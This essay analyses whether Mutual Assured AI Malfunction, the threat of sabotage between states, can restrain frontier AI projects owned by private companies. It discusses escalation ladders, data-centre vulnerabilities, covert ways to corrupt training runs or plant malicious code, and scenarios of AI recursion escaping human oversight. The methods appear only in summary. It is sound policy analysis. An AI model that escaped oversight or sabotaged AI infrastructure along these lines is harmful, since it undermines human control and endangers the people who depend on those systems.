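# Can threats of sabotage between states govern AI built by private companies?

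## The threat of sabotage and the companies it is meant to restrain

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to restrain dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) projects through the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) published it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if a state bids aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and that a state that foresees this has good reason to hold back. MAIM is the best-known form of sabotage deterrence, which means discouraging a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it, or to do other harm, if it goes ahead.

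States would make the threats of sabotage, but the AI projects they threaten mostly belong to companies. Frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. They answer to investors and customers, and their executives decide what to train next. Each company's home government has legal authority over it, but did not start its projects and may know little about them. A threat from a rival state, meaning a foreign state that fears a project, therefore has to change what a company does. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), mainly discusses how such threats would change the conduct of another state.

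### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear arsenals. They add that promises of peaceful use would not help much. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises and would treat an American monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its existence.

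Scholars dispute how much such an advantage would matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. The paper adds that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike can still make a government quick to attack. Sabotage deterrence depends on this fear, since a state will act on what it believes about the other side's AI.

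A state might also fear that its rival would lose control of the system. If a superintelligence pursued goals that its makers never intended, everyone would suffer, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a country's allies to be alarmed. A rival that fears domination through a company has to assume that the home government would eventually get to use the company's model. The fear of lost control doesn't depend on that assumption, because even a firm with no political ambitions could lose control of a dangerous system.

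An intelligence recursion would raise both fears. Hendrycks and Khoja define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development"; at present, people direct the research and AI helps. In a recursion, a large fleet of AI systems would design the next generation of systems, which would then design its own successors, with very little human oversight. Because a company can run many copies at once and the copies work at machine speed, a lead of a few months could grow into one that nobody can close. The lack of oversight also makes loss of control more likely. The critic David Abecassis raises the possibility that the process could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years more plausible. Companies have commercial reasons to want a recursion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share prospectus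 as making it the core business plan.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, predicts that no superpower would stay passive while a rival pursued superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They grant that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But they point out that superintelligence is still hypothetical, that officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not finish off the rival's programme. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to picture either one risking war over activity that looks harmless. They think a preventive attack would become much more likely if the other side's leading systems were clearly already improving themselves in a runaway fashion. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,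 so the confrontation that MAIM is meant to manage may still be some way off.

### The ladder, and the lines that trigger it

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gains. A bank vault deters burglars by denial, while the threat of prison deters them by punishment. MAIM is mainly a denial threat, since a state that starts a forbidden project should expect not to finish it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND pointed out a weakness in relying on denial alone. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it, so defiance leaves it little worse off.

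Part of the answer lies in the escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe responses. The 2025 ladder begins with espionage and has four thresholds above it. A state crosses the first when it moves from watching a project to secretly interfering with it, and the second when it moves to open cyberattacks, which the victim can recognise as attacks. It crosses the third when it physically damages the facilities where the AI runs. It crosses the fourth when it goes beyond the AI project to wider hostilities and threatens other things its rival values. Responses below the fourth threshold work mostly by denial, and punishment becomes a major element only above it.

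Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the escalation ladder known in advance. A government that knows the sequence can interpret mild interference as a warning that worse may follow, and is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. It can also judge from each step how strongly the other side objects.

Crossing a red line sets off the ladder. A red line is an act or level of capability that a state says or implies would bring a response, and MAIM's main one is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape anyone's expectations as a threshold, because there is no agreed test for it. But they argue that a red line need not be exact, since deterrence works by shaping a rival's perception of risk, and deliberate vagueness backed by continuing talks can do that too.

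The proposal includes measures to make the threat of sabotage safer to live with. States would build AI facilities far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would open data centres to some form of inspection, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival could read as preparation for a rush to superintelligence. But in the United States at least, the companies that own the buildings largely decide where to build, whom to let in and how much to spend on security. States would therefore depend on companies to carry out these measures, even before any state threatened sabotage.

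### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, but the resemblance is loose. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterwards, whereas under MAIM states would respond before a project succeeds, in order to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold drew this contrast in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and MAIM's defenders accept it. Hendrycks and Khoja liken their scheme to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aims to stop Iran from building a weapon.

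Nuclear retaliation requires forces that survive the first strike and a victim that knows whom to strike back at. MAIM requires neither. Sabotage can make a project fail, and the prospect of failure can discourage the next one, even if nobody learns who was responsible. But states do need to know what a project is doing early enough to sabotage it before it produces superintelligence. MAIM also has a more modest aim. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on arrangements that they can verify.

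Another difference from nuclear deterrence, which matters more for companies, is that the government that receives the threat usually doesn't run the AI project. Governments own nuclear arsenals, so in the Cold War the people who received the threat could themselves launch the missiles or hold them back.

### Who builds frontier AI, who pays for it and who owns the machines

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much computing power five leading developers in the United States each used at the end of 2025. In equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

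OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI. Oracle owns the next largest by computing power, which serves OpenAI, and Amazon owns the third largest, which serves Anthropic. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older site owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All other owners, including those in China, held at most 29%.

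The same machines are used both to develop AI and to run it for users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training and half to serve its users, who number about a billion.

Private money pays for AI development, and the financing ties the companies to one another. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic has committed far more than it raised to computing alone. The journalist Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports computing commitments of $895.4 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $17 billion a quarter. At least $269 billion of what Anthropic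 owes for computing will go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Amazon and Google are also major shareholders, with projected stakes of 14.7% and 13.7% after the sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes.

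According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally chooses the majority of the board. The directors must balance profit against the interests of the people Anthropic affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. None of Anthropic's five main classes of shares gives the US government a special role.

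In China the boundary between company and state is harder to draw. DeepSeek's founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly all of the company and refused outside money for years. In 2026 he accepted more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, investors had to join a partnership that he manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. Only China's state-backed AI investment fund invested directly and kept its votes. It put in around $150 million, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, or about 2% of the money raised. The fund cannot outvote Liang, but it makes the state a direct shareholder, which even Tencent, the internet company and a far larger investor, is not.

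A second funding round in the autumn valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) names Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL as the largest contributors, followed closely by the state-owned operator China Mobile. Deals involving investors with government links have also become more common across Chinese AI, rising from fewer than 10 annually before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook reported by Fortune (2026).

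### Three ways a threat can reach a private project

Suppose an American firm that rents its computers from a cloud company is about to begin an intelligence recursion, and a rival state wants to prevent it. The state's threat of sabotage could work in three ways.

Sabotage could disable a company's AI project directly. This is the mechanism that *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), describes most directly. Private ownership makes the least difference here, because the rival state doesn't have to persuade anyone at the firm or in its home government. The rival needs the means to do the damage and must know which project to target and where it runs. Once it carries out the sabotage, deterrence has failed and the rival is relying on prevention instead. It may have to act more than once, since a firm with money and several cloud suppliers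 can try again elsewhere. Much of the damage would fall on others, such as the owner of the building and the customers whose services run there.

Or the company could stop voluntarily, if its executives, directors and investors decided that the recursion was not worth the risk of losing computers and customers. The cloud company might decide this first and refuse to host the work. In either case, the people deciding must know of the threat and believe that it applies to them. They will also ask whether their competitors are going to stop, because a company that gives up a recursion while another continues loses the benefits and may gain no safety by doing so.

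The last possibility is that the rival state threatens Washington, and Washington orders the company to stop. Political scientists call this triadic coercion, which means threatening a state so that it will restrain a private or nonstate actor on its territory. This version best fits MAIM's language of states deterring states, and it leaves the most room for punishment, because the rival can threaten things unrelated to AI. It also requires the most from the home government, which must know what the company is doing, have the legal power to stop it, and prefer a quarrel with one of its own most valuable companies to one with a foreign power.

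A rival state could attempt all three at once, but they can interfere with one another. An attack that cripples one firm's project might frighten the other firms into caution. It might equally persuade the home government to protect the industry, which would make that government unwilling to pass on foreign demands. Different evidence would also count against each of the three. Proof that Washington has no legal power to halt a training run would greatly weaken the case for triadic coercion but hardly affect the case for direct sabotage. Proof that rivals cannot tell one data centre's work from another's would mainly weaken the case for direct sabotage.

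## The case that threats between states reach private companies

MAIM's proponents don't think it matters much that companies, rather than governments, build frontier AI. Hendrycks explained why in a podcast interview soon after the proposal came out, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He expected the companies to put more than 90% of their effort into raising money for more computing power, and he considered their behaviour "largely preset" by competition. He thought their executives could not slow down much even if they wanted to. In his view, it mattered more whether states deterred one another from building superintelligence, so he advised worried citizens to press their governments instead of the firms.

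*Superintelligence Strategy* and the replies that Hendrycks and Khoja wrote six months later together make roughly this argument about companies. Large data centres are exposed to attack, whoever owns them, and company security is too weak to keep out a capable state. A rival can therefore disrupt a project without help from the home government, and a government that sees its AI industry at risk has good reason to restrain that industry. The proponents argue least for the claim about restraint, which is the only one about what anyone in the threatened country would decide to do rather than what a rival can break.

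### Why ownership does not protect a data centre

Hendrycks and Khoja begin by noting that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, out of reach of missiles. They also argue that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could try to protect itself against these threats, but that would take a long time, and its competitors would get ahead meanwhile. All of this applies whether the building belongs to a private company such as Oracle or to the Pentagon.

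An attacker may not need to damage the building itself. Hendrycks said in the interview that disabling a nearby power plant would be enough, and he thought missile strikes "pretty needless". Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists other options in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, such as secretly hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections.

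Events in 2026 supported the claim about exposure. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack disrupted banking, ride-hailing and payments across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). More than six months later, a site in each country was still mostly offline, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by MSN, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Amazon told customers that it could not restore data they had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

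Amazon's ownership gave these sites no protection. But Iran was already at war, it was retaliating rather than trying to stop AI research, and the sites were within range of its drones. A physical strike on a data centre in Texas, by contrast, would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Against such a target, MAIM relies mainly on cyberattacks and covert interference, so the threat's strength depends heavily on how well companies can keep intruders out.

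Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs "remarkably lax". In the interview, Hendrycks said that with one undiscovered flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, China could follow nearly everything that goes on at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He added that at least a tenth of the top researchers at these firms are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through relatives at home, though he was not claiming that they were spies. He offered no evidence for these remarks. Ruining a company's training run would also take much more than reading its messages. But an intruder who has broken in to spy has already done part of the work of sabotage, and would not need the US government's permission to do the rest.

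### Why the proponents want companies to stay exposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the companies' own efforts "AI Manhattan Projects", after the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, which puts private projects on the same footing as state ones. Hendrycks and Khoja later justified this on the grounds that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has discussed doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. A foreign defence ministry can't safely assume that these plans will fail.

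Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn against an actual Manhattan Project, in which the US government would lead a rush to superintelligence. Hendrycks, who called such a project "extremely escalatory", argued in the interview that Washington couldn't hide one. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also argued that the United States couldn't count on a large enough lead, since Chinese developers were already close behind.

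This warning does not obviously fit with the name that the same paper gives to private projects. If a company's project is as alarming as a government's, then a government takeover should add little provocation. The best answer is probably that gathering the country's researchers in the desert for a crash programme would reveal a government's intent in a way that selling chatbots to the public does not reveal a company's. If so, ownership matters to some extent, and rivals may well react later and more cautiously to a private project because they can't be sure that it is a bid for dominance.

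Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want firms to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but they advise against trying to make the firms proof against espionage by a superpower, partly for practical reasons. Hendrycks said that a firm would have to consider dismissing its Chinese staff, requiring security clearances and moving everyone to secure premises, and that spies could still hack key executives' phones. The effort would take years and make the firm less competitive.

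He also thinks that some visibility between rivals is stabilising, because a state that can see into a foreign lab has less reason to attack it out of fear of what might be inside. His precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed states to fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours deterrence over racing, supports the advice for a different reason. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour.

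All this explains why leaving companies exposed might help keep the peace, but not why a company would agree to it when it has its own reasons to stop foreign spies from copying its most valuable product. The proponents' best answer is that security strong enough to stop a superpower is slow to build and expensive, so competitive firms will neglect it without being asked. This prediction could fail, because companies may spend more on protection as their models become more valuable.

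### Prevention without retaliation or blame

Hendrycks and Khoja's point that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker is especially useful when the target is a firm. Retaliation has to fall on someone, and with a private project it is hard to say on whom. Should Russia punish Washington for a training run that OpenAI started and the White House barely knew about? Under MAIM, Russia can stop the run and leave the question of blame open, at least as a matter of strategy. (International law may be less accommodating.)

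An attacking state can also benefit from staying anonymous. A company has no armed forces to hit back with, and its home government will find it harder to justify a counterattack if it can't show who wrecked the project. The company loses the same computing time and months of work whoever was responsible.

Secret sabotage is much better at stopping a project than at discouraging the next one. If an intruder secretly corrupts a training run, the engineers will probably look for an ordinary fault, fix whatever they find and start again, because runs also fail from software bugs, bad data and faulty chips. For the damage to change the company's plans, its leaders must recognise it as sabotage and connect it with the activity that the rival wants stopped, such as automated research. Deterrence therefore fails if the attack looks like an accident, but Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it can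 work when the attacker is unidentified.

The early steps of the escalation ladder are supposed to warn a government. But when the target is a private company, its engineers see the warning first. The government may hear of it late or not at all, and may not know what the company was doing when the attack came.

Delaney mentions that China might plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust the model for sensitive work. This tactic would be harder to overlook, because even a false claim could be costly for a firm that sells to banks and government departments.

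### From a broken project to a changed decision

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the hope that the mere threat of sabotage could lead countries to "self-police and avoid provocative AI development". The Center for AI Safety's own summary, *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter, also suggests that the threat alone could be enough. In a country where private firms build the AI, self-policing means the government polices the firms.

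Proponents leave out some of the reasons to think that threats between states can reach private companies. If one company began a recursion, a rival state might respond by blocking the supply of chips that all the company's competitors need, so a government that restrained that company would be protecting the rest of the industry. It would also be protecting its own citizens from a system that might escape control. Delaney adds political reasons. He thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that Washington could avoid appearing to give in by presenting a halt as its own safety decision. China might also agree to limit its own AI in return, which would matter a good deal to American firms that would otherwise fear losing ground to Chinese ones.

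But a government can't restrain a project it hasn't heard about. Hendrycks himself imagined officials in the White House Situation Room learning of a big new Chinese project, asking how far American companies had got, and discovering that the government no longer required those companies to report. He suspected that China knew more about American AI firms than Washington did. If he was right, China could sabotage those firms more easily, and Washington would find it harder to police them. He suggested restoring some reporting, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. But a reporting requirement wouldn't by itself give the government the power to stop a recursion. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), finds no meaningful regulation of either the race between companies or the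 race between superpowers, only financial and physical limits.

Delaney acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, but he models the country as a single decision-maker because he thinks Washington would probably take a more active role once China attacked. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

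Multiplying 70% by 60% gives a 42% chance that sabotage delays American developers by six months or more. The chance that it does so and the United States also backs down is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much harder it is to change a decision than to damage a project. They also leave out the possibility that a company carries on after Washington backs down. A one in four chance of that would reduce the 25% to about 19%.

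Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats would be useful even against a rival that races regardless, because a rival that expects sabotage has to divert resources from research to protection. They also argue that if the threats apply mainly to recursion, other ways of developing AI become relatively safer and more attractive. This second argument may apply even better to companies than to states, because a firm that gives up fully automated research can still use its computers to serve customers. Hendrycks expects competition to move into fields such as robotics, AI chips and drones.

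Whether companies would change course depends on how the threat affects them. If competition determines what they do, as Hendrycks believes, a threat that made recursion unprofitable for every firm could stop them all, even if their executives cared little about safety. Sabotaging a single firm might only send its customers to a competitor. Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that corporations as well as nations face pressure to accept the risks of recursion. He also doubts that a few months' delay would achieve much, since developers presumably keep backups. A large company can also absorb a lot of damage. Amazon, which lost the Gulf sites, has committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026.

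Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American power grid as a case where deterrence works without precise red lines, since no state has brought it down with a cyberattack. Private companies own much of that grid, so the example shows that deterrence between states can extend to private property. But the threat there restrains a foreign government that might attack the property, while MAIM has to restrain the company that owns it.

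Iran has already threatened a site meant for a frontier AI company. On 3 April 2026 a general in its Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening OpenAI's planned $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi. Days earlier the Guard had declared 18 American technology companies legitimate military targets, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to Small Wars Journal, the general said that Iran would strike if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was threatening a company's project to restrain the United States, which is triadic coercion in reverse. By September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for the site, according to the Journal story carried by MSN. OpenAI did not comment, and the threat may not be the reason. Even if it is, OpenAI can rent computers elsewhere and keep training the same models.

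## The case that private ownership weakens the threat

MAIM's early critics wrote mainly about states, and they doubted that threats of sabotage would work even between governments. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worried that the threat would fail to deter and might provoke a war. Before reviewing the debate, Delaney wrote a more sceptical essay with Peter Wildeford, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In that essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argued that MAIM lacks most of the features that keep nuclear deterrence stable.

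David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to advanced AI, lists the conditions for a threat to deter in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The red line must be drawn so that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and must be both able and willing to carry out the threat. The other side must respond to costs and benefits, and the cost must exceed what it hopes to gain.

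Abecassis assumes that the American and Chinese governments both make and receive the threats. When the project is private, the American government receives the threat, but a cloud company may lose a building and an AI developer decides whether to continue. This division strengthens some of the critics' objections and weakens others.

### Whether a state would dare to attack a company

Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM's biggest problem is that threats can deter the saboteur too. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack on a data centre would probably be even more dangerous for the attacker. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither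 country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Neither essay addresses whether private ownership of the target matters. For quiet sabotage, it probably helps the attacker. If a foreign intruder spoiled a training run at a Pentagon laboratory, the president would face strong pressure to respond. If the same thing happened at a private firm, he could treat it as a crime or a commercial loss and leave it to the police and the insurers.

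Open destruction is riskier. A commercial data centre may also run services for banks, hospitals and government departments, so an attack on it harms many people who have nothing to do with AI research. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

Private ownership also lets a company that starts a recursion keep much of the profit while the whole country bears the risk of war. The threat of American retaliation protects the company at no extra charge, and the more the company trusts that protection, the less a foreign threat will worry it.

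Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate, and that MAIM at least gives it some structure. *Against racing to AGI* also compares racing with deterrence but can't determine which carries the higher risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply addresses only the charge that MAIM is dangerous and doesn't show that a state would carry out the threat.

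The escalation ladder is a better answer, because a rival can begin with intrusions that nobody would go to war over. But the proponents' own evidence suggests that going much further would be risky. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have indicated that sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to find out where the limit lies. They use this to show that vague threats can deter. It also suggests that a rival would hesitate to disable the power plant next to a data centre, which Hendrycks has proposed as an alternative to missiles. The credibility objection therefore holds for open attacks on American soil, but is much weaker for covert attacks, where private ownership makes a strong response less likely.

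### Whether anyone would accept the attack as self-defence

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and regard missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". They think MAIM would work only if governments started treating very large training runs or data centres as acts of war. Delaney later noted that this objection applies mainly to physical strikes, since states already hack one another routinely.

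Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence against it. They expect norms to change to accept the threat of sabotage, just as nuclear deterrence came to seem normal although it would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Private ownership makes the legitimacy problem worse, because a claim of self-defence is most convincing when there is an aggressor. A company training the next version of a popular product is not obviously trying to dominate anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, predicts that if the US government leaves AI to companies, development will look like business as usual and China will feel less need to race or to sabotage American projects. It lists as an open question whether states have sabotaged private companies before.

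This protection is limited because a rival could appeal to the danger of losing control of AI, which exists even if no one has hostile intentions. But that argument depends on convincing other governments that the danger is real and near.

Timing makes this harder. Mazarr argues that whichever side reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks can then prevent the attack. A rival that wants to be safe must therefore act early, while the project still looks like product development. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, in which case there may never be an obvious moment to intervene. (Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers doubts that rivals could observe progress reliably in the first place.)

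Hendrycks and Khoja are right that norms can change, and states at war already attack commercial data centres, as Iran did in the Gulf. In peacetime, though, a state would have a much better case for preventive strikes against a government crash programme than against a company's next release. The legitimacy objection therefore still holds, especially for private projects.

### How quickly a company could recover

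Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it relatively easy to sabotage an AI project. Their critics doubt the damage would last. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move training to another, and that new methods may spread training across many sites.

Abecassis argues in the MIRI essay that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end. Even if they noticed late, they could go back to the last good saved version. Abecassis adds that it would be hard to destroy enough hardware with a cyberweapon. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI hardware varies in design and different organisations operate it, so someone would probably discover an attack and switch off the power before the damage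 spread everywhere.

He also reports on two tabletop exercises in which players represent the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's projects, but in the games he had seen, cyberwarfare and missile strikes slowed AI development without stopping it. He admits that the sample is limited. *Against racing to AGI* likewise expects deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular site. It adds that few cyberattacks have done very serious damage, even during wars between states with strong cyber forces.

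Abecassis's essay touches on private industry only twice, and one of those passages, his remark about different organisations, has further implications. A developer that rents computing power from several cloud companies already has somewhere to move its work. If the developer fails, its researchers can join a competitor and take their knowledge with them. A secret government project at a single site in the desert would have neither advantage.

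But a company lacks some of a government's means of recovery. It can't requisition a competitor's computers, and other customers may already have reserved the spare capacity. Its investors may refuse to pay for a replacement that a rival state could destroy again, whereas a government can draw on taxes. A company would probably recover faster than a state project from an attack on one site, but more slowly from a campaign that hit several suppliers or frightened its lenders.

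Proponents of MAIM can accept much of this, since it is meant only to delay dangerous projects for some years. Even a shorter delay could help. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay might have allowed China to catch up.

The recovery objection therefore refutes the claim that one attack could end a project, but not the claim that sabotage could delay one. The length of the delay also depends on whether policy makes recovery easier. Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since co-written *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

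### Several developers in one country

Wildeford and Delaney treat each country's AI effort as a single unit, so they miss a difficulty that would have helped their case. Delaying one company does not delay its country by the same amount. Suppose five American firms would reach an intelligence recursion in January, February, March, May and October without interference. Disabling the first firm for a year would delay the first American recursion by only a month, because the second firm would get there in February. To delay it until July, a rival would have to disable four firms.

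An attack on the leading firm alone can't delay the country by more than that firm's head start over the next one. That head start looks small, at least in computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were almost level at the end of 2025. The other firms might even speed up if they gained the victim's customers and researchers.

The difficulty comes from the number of developers, not from private ownership itself, since a government could run several competing laboratories and a private monopoly would be a single target. But competition has produced several American developers, and a national project might well merge them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that such a merger could make a later halt simpler, because fewer developers would have to coordinate.

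A rival could try to get round the problem by attacking something all the firms need, such as the supply of advanced chips. But this would also hurt firms that had obeyed the threat. A company that expects to lose its chips because a competitor has started a recursion might as well start one itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare facilities that only run consumer services, which would give companies some reason to hold back. This would be difficult, because companies use the same machines for research and for serving customers.

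A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that stealing a model could count as a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between China and the United States. If China sabotages the leading American firm, another American firm takes the lead, whereas copying the leading firm's model helps China catch up. But theft would not prevent a loss of control, and might make one more likely by giving more people access to the dangerous model.

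The best defense of MAIM is that a threat to Washington could affect every firm at once. The government could order all five companies in the example to stop and assure each one that the others had stopped too. The many-developers problem is therefore a serious obstacle to direct sabotage, but it makes triadic coercion more valuable if the home government is able and willing to give the order.

### What defiance would cost a company and its government

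If defying the threat leaves a state little worse off than obeying it, as Rehman and colleagues argued, the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis agrees that the punishment is too weak, because a delay will not deter leaders who believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance. But he allows that the risk of losing a huge investment might deter a cautious government.

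The objection is weaker when a company makes the choice. Rehman and colleagues were thinking of a state that wants the project for its own security. A company that gives up a recursion still has a business to run, but if it defies the threat and an attack destroys its data centres, it may lose much of that business too. A company can therefore have more to lose from defying the threat than a state does.

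This is only true if the attack damages the wider business. Quiet interference with one training run might waste a few weeks of a large developer's computing, and a firm that hoped to lead the industry might accept that risk. To frighten the firm, a rival state would have to threaten the services that bring in its revenue. But banks, public bodies and other customers depend on those services, so attacking them is more likely than quiet interference to provoke the home government.

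For the home government, private ownership makes the objection stronger. If Washington orders a company to stop, it may face lawsuits, angry investors and accusations of giving in to blackmail, whereas if China sabotages the project, Washington can blame China. Obeying the threat could therefore hurt American politicians more than letting the sabotage happen. Abecassis makes the related point that a government may let companies press ahead because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning the race.

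Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if a state ignores repeated warnings and fortifies its projects, its rivals will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". That inference is much less reliable when the project belongs to a company. The company may have strengthened its security to stop thieves from copying its product, and it may have continued the project because the US government never passed on the warnings. A rival could then punish the United States for a decision its government didn't make.

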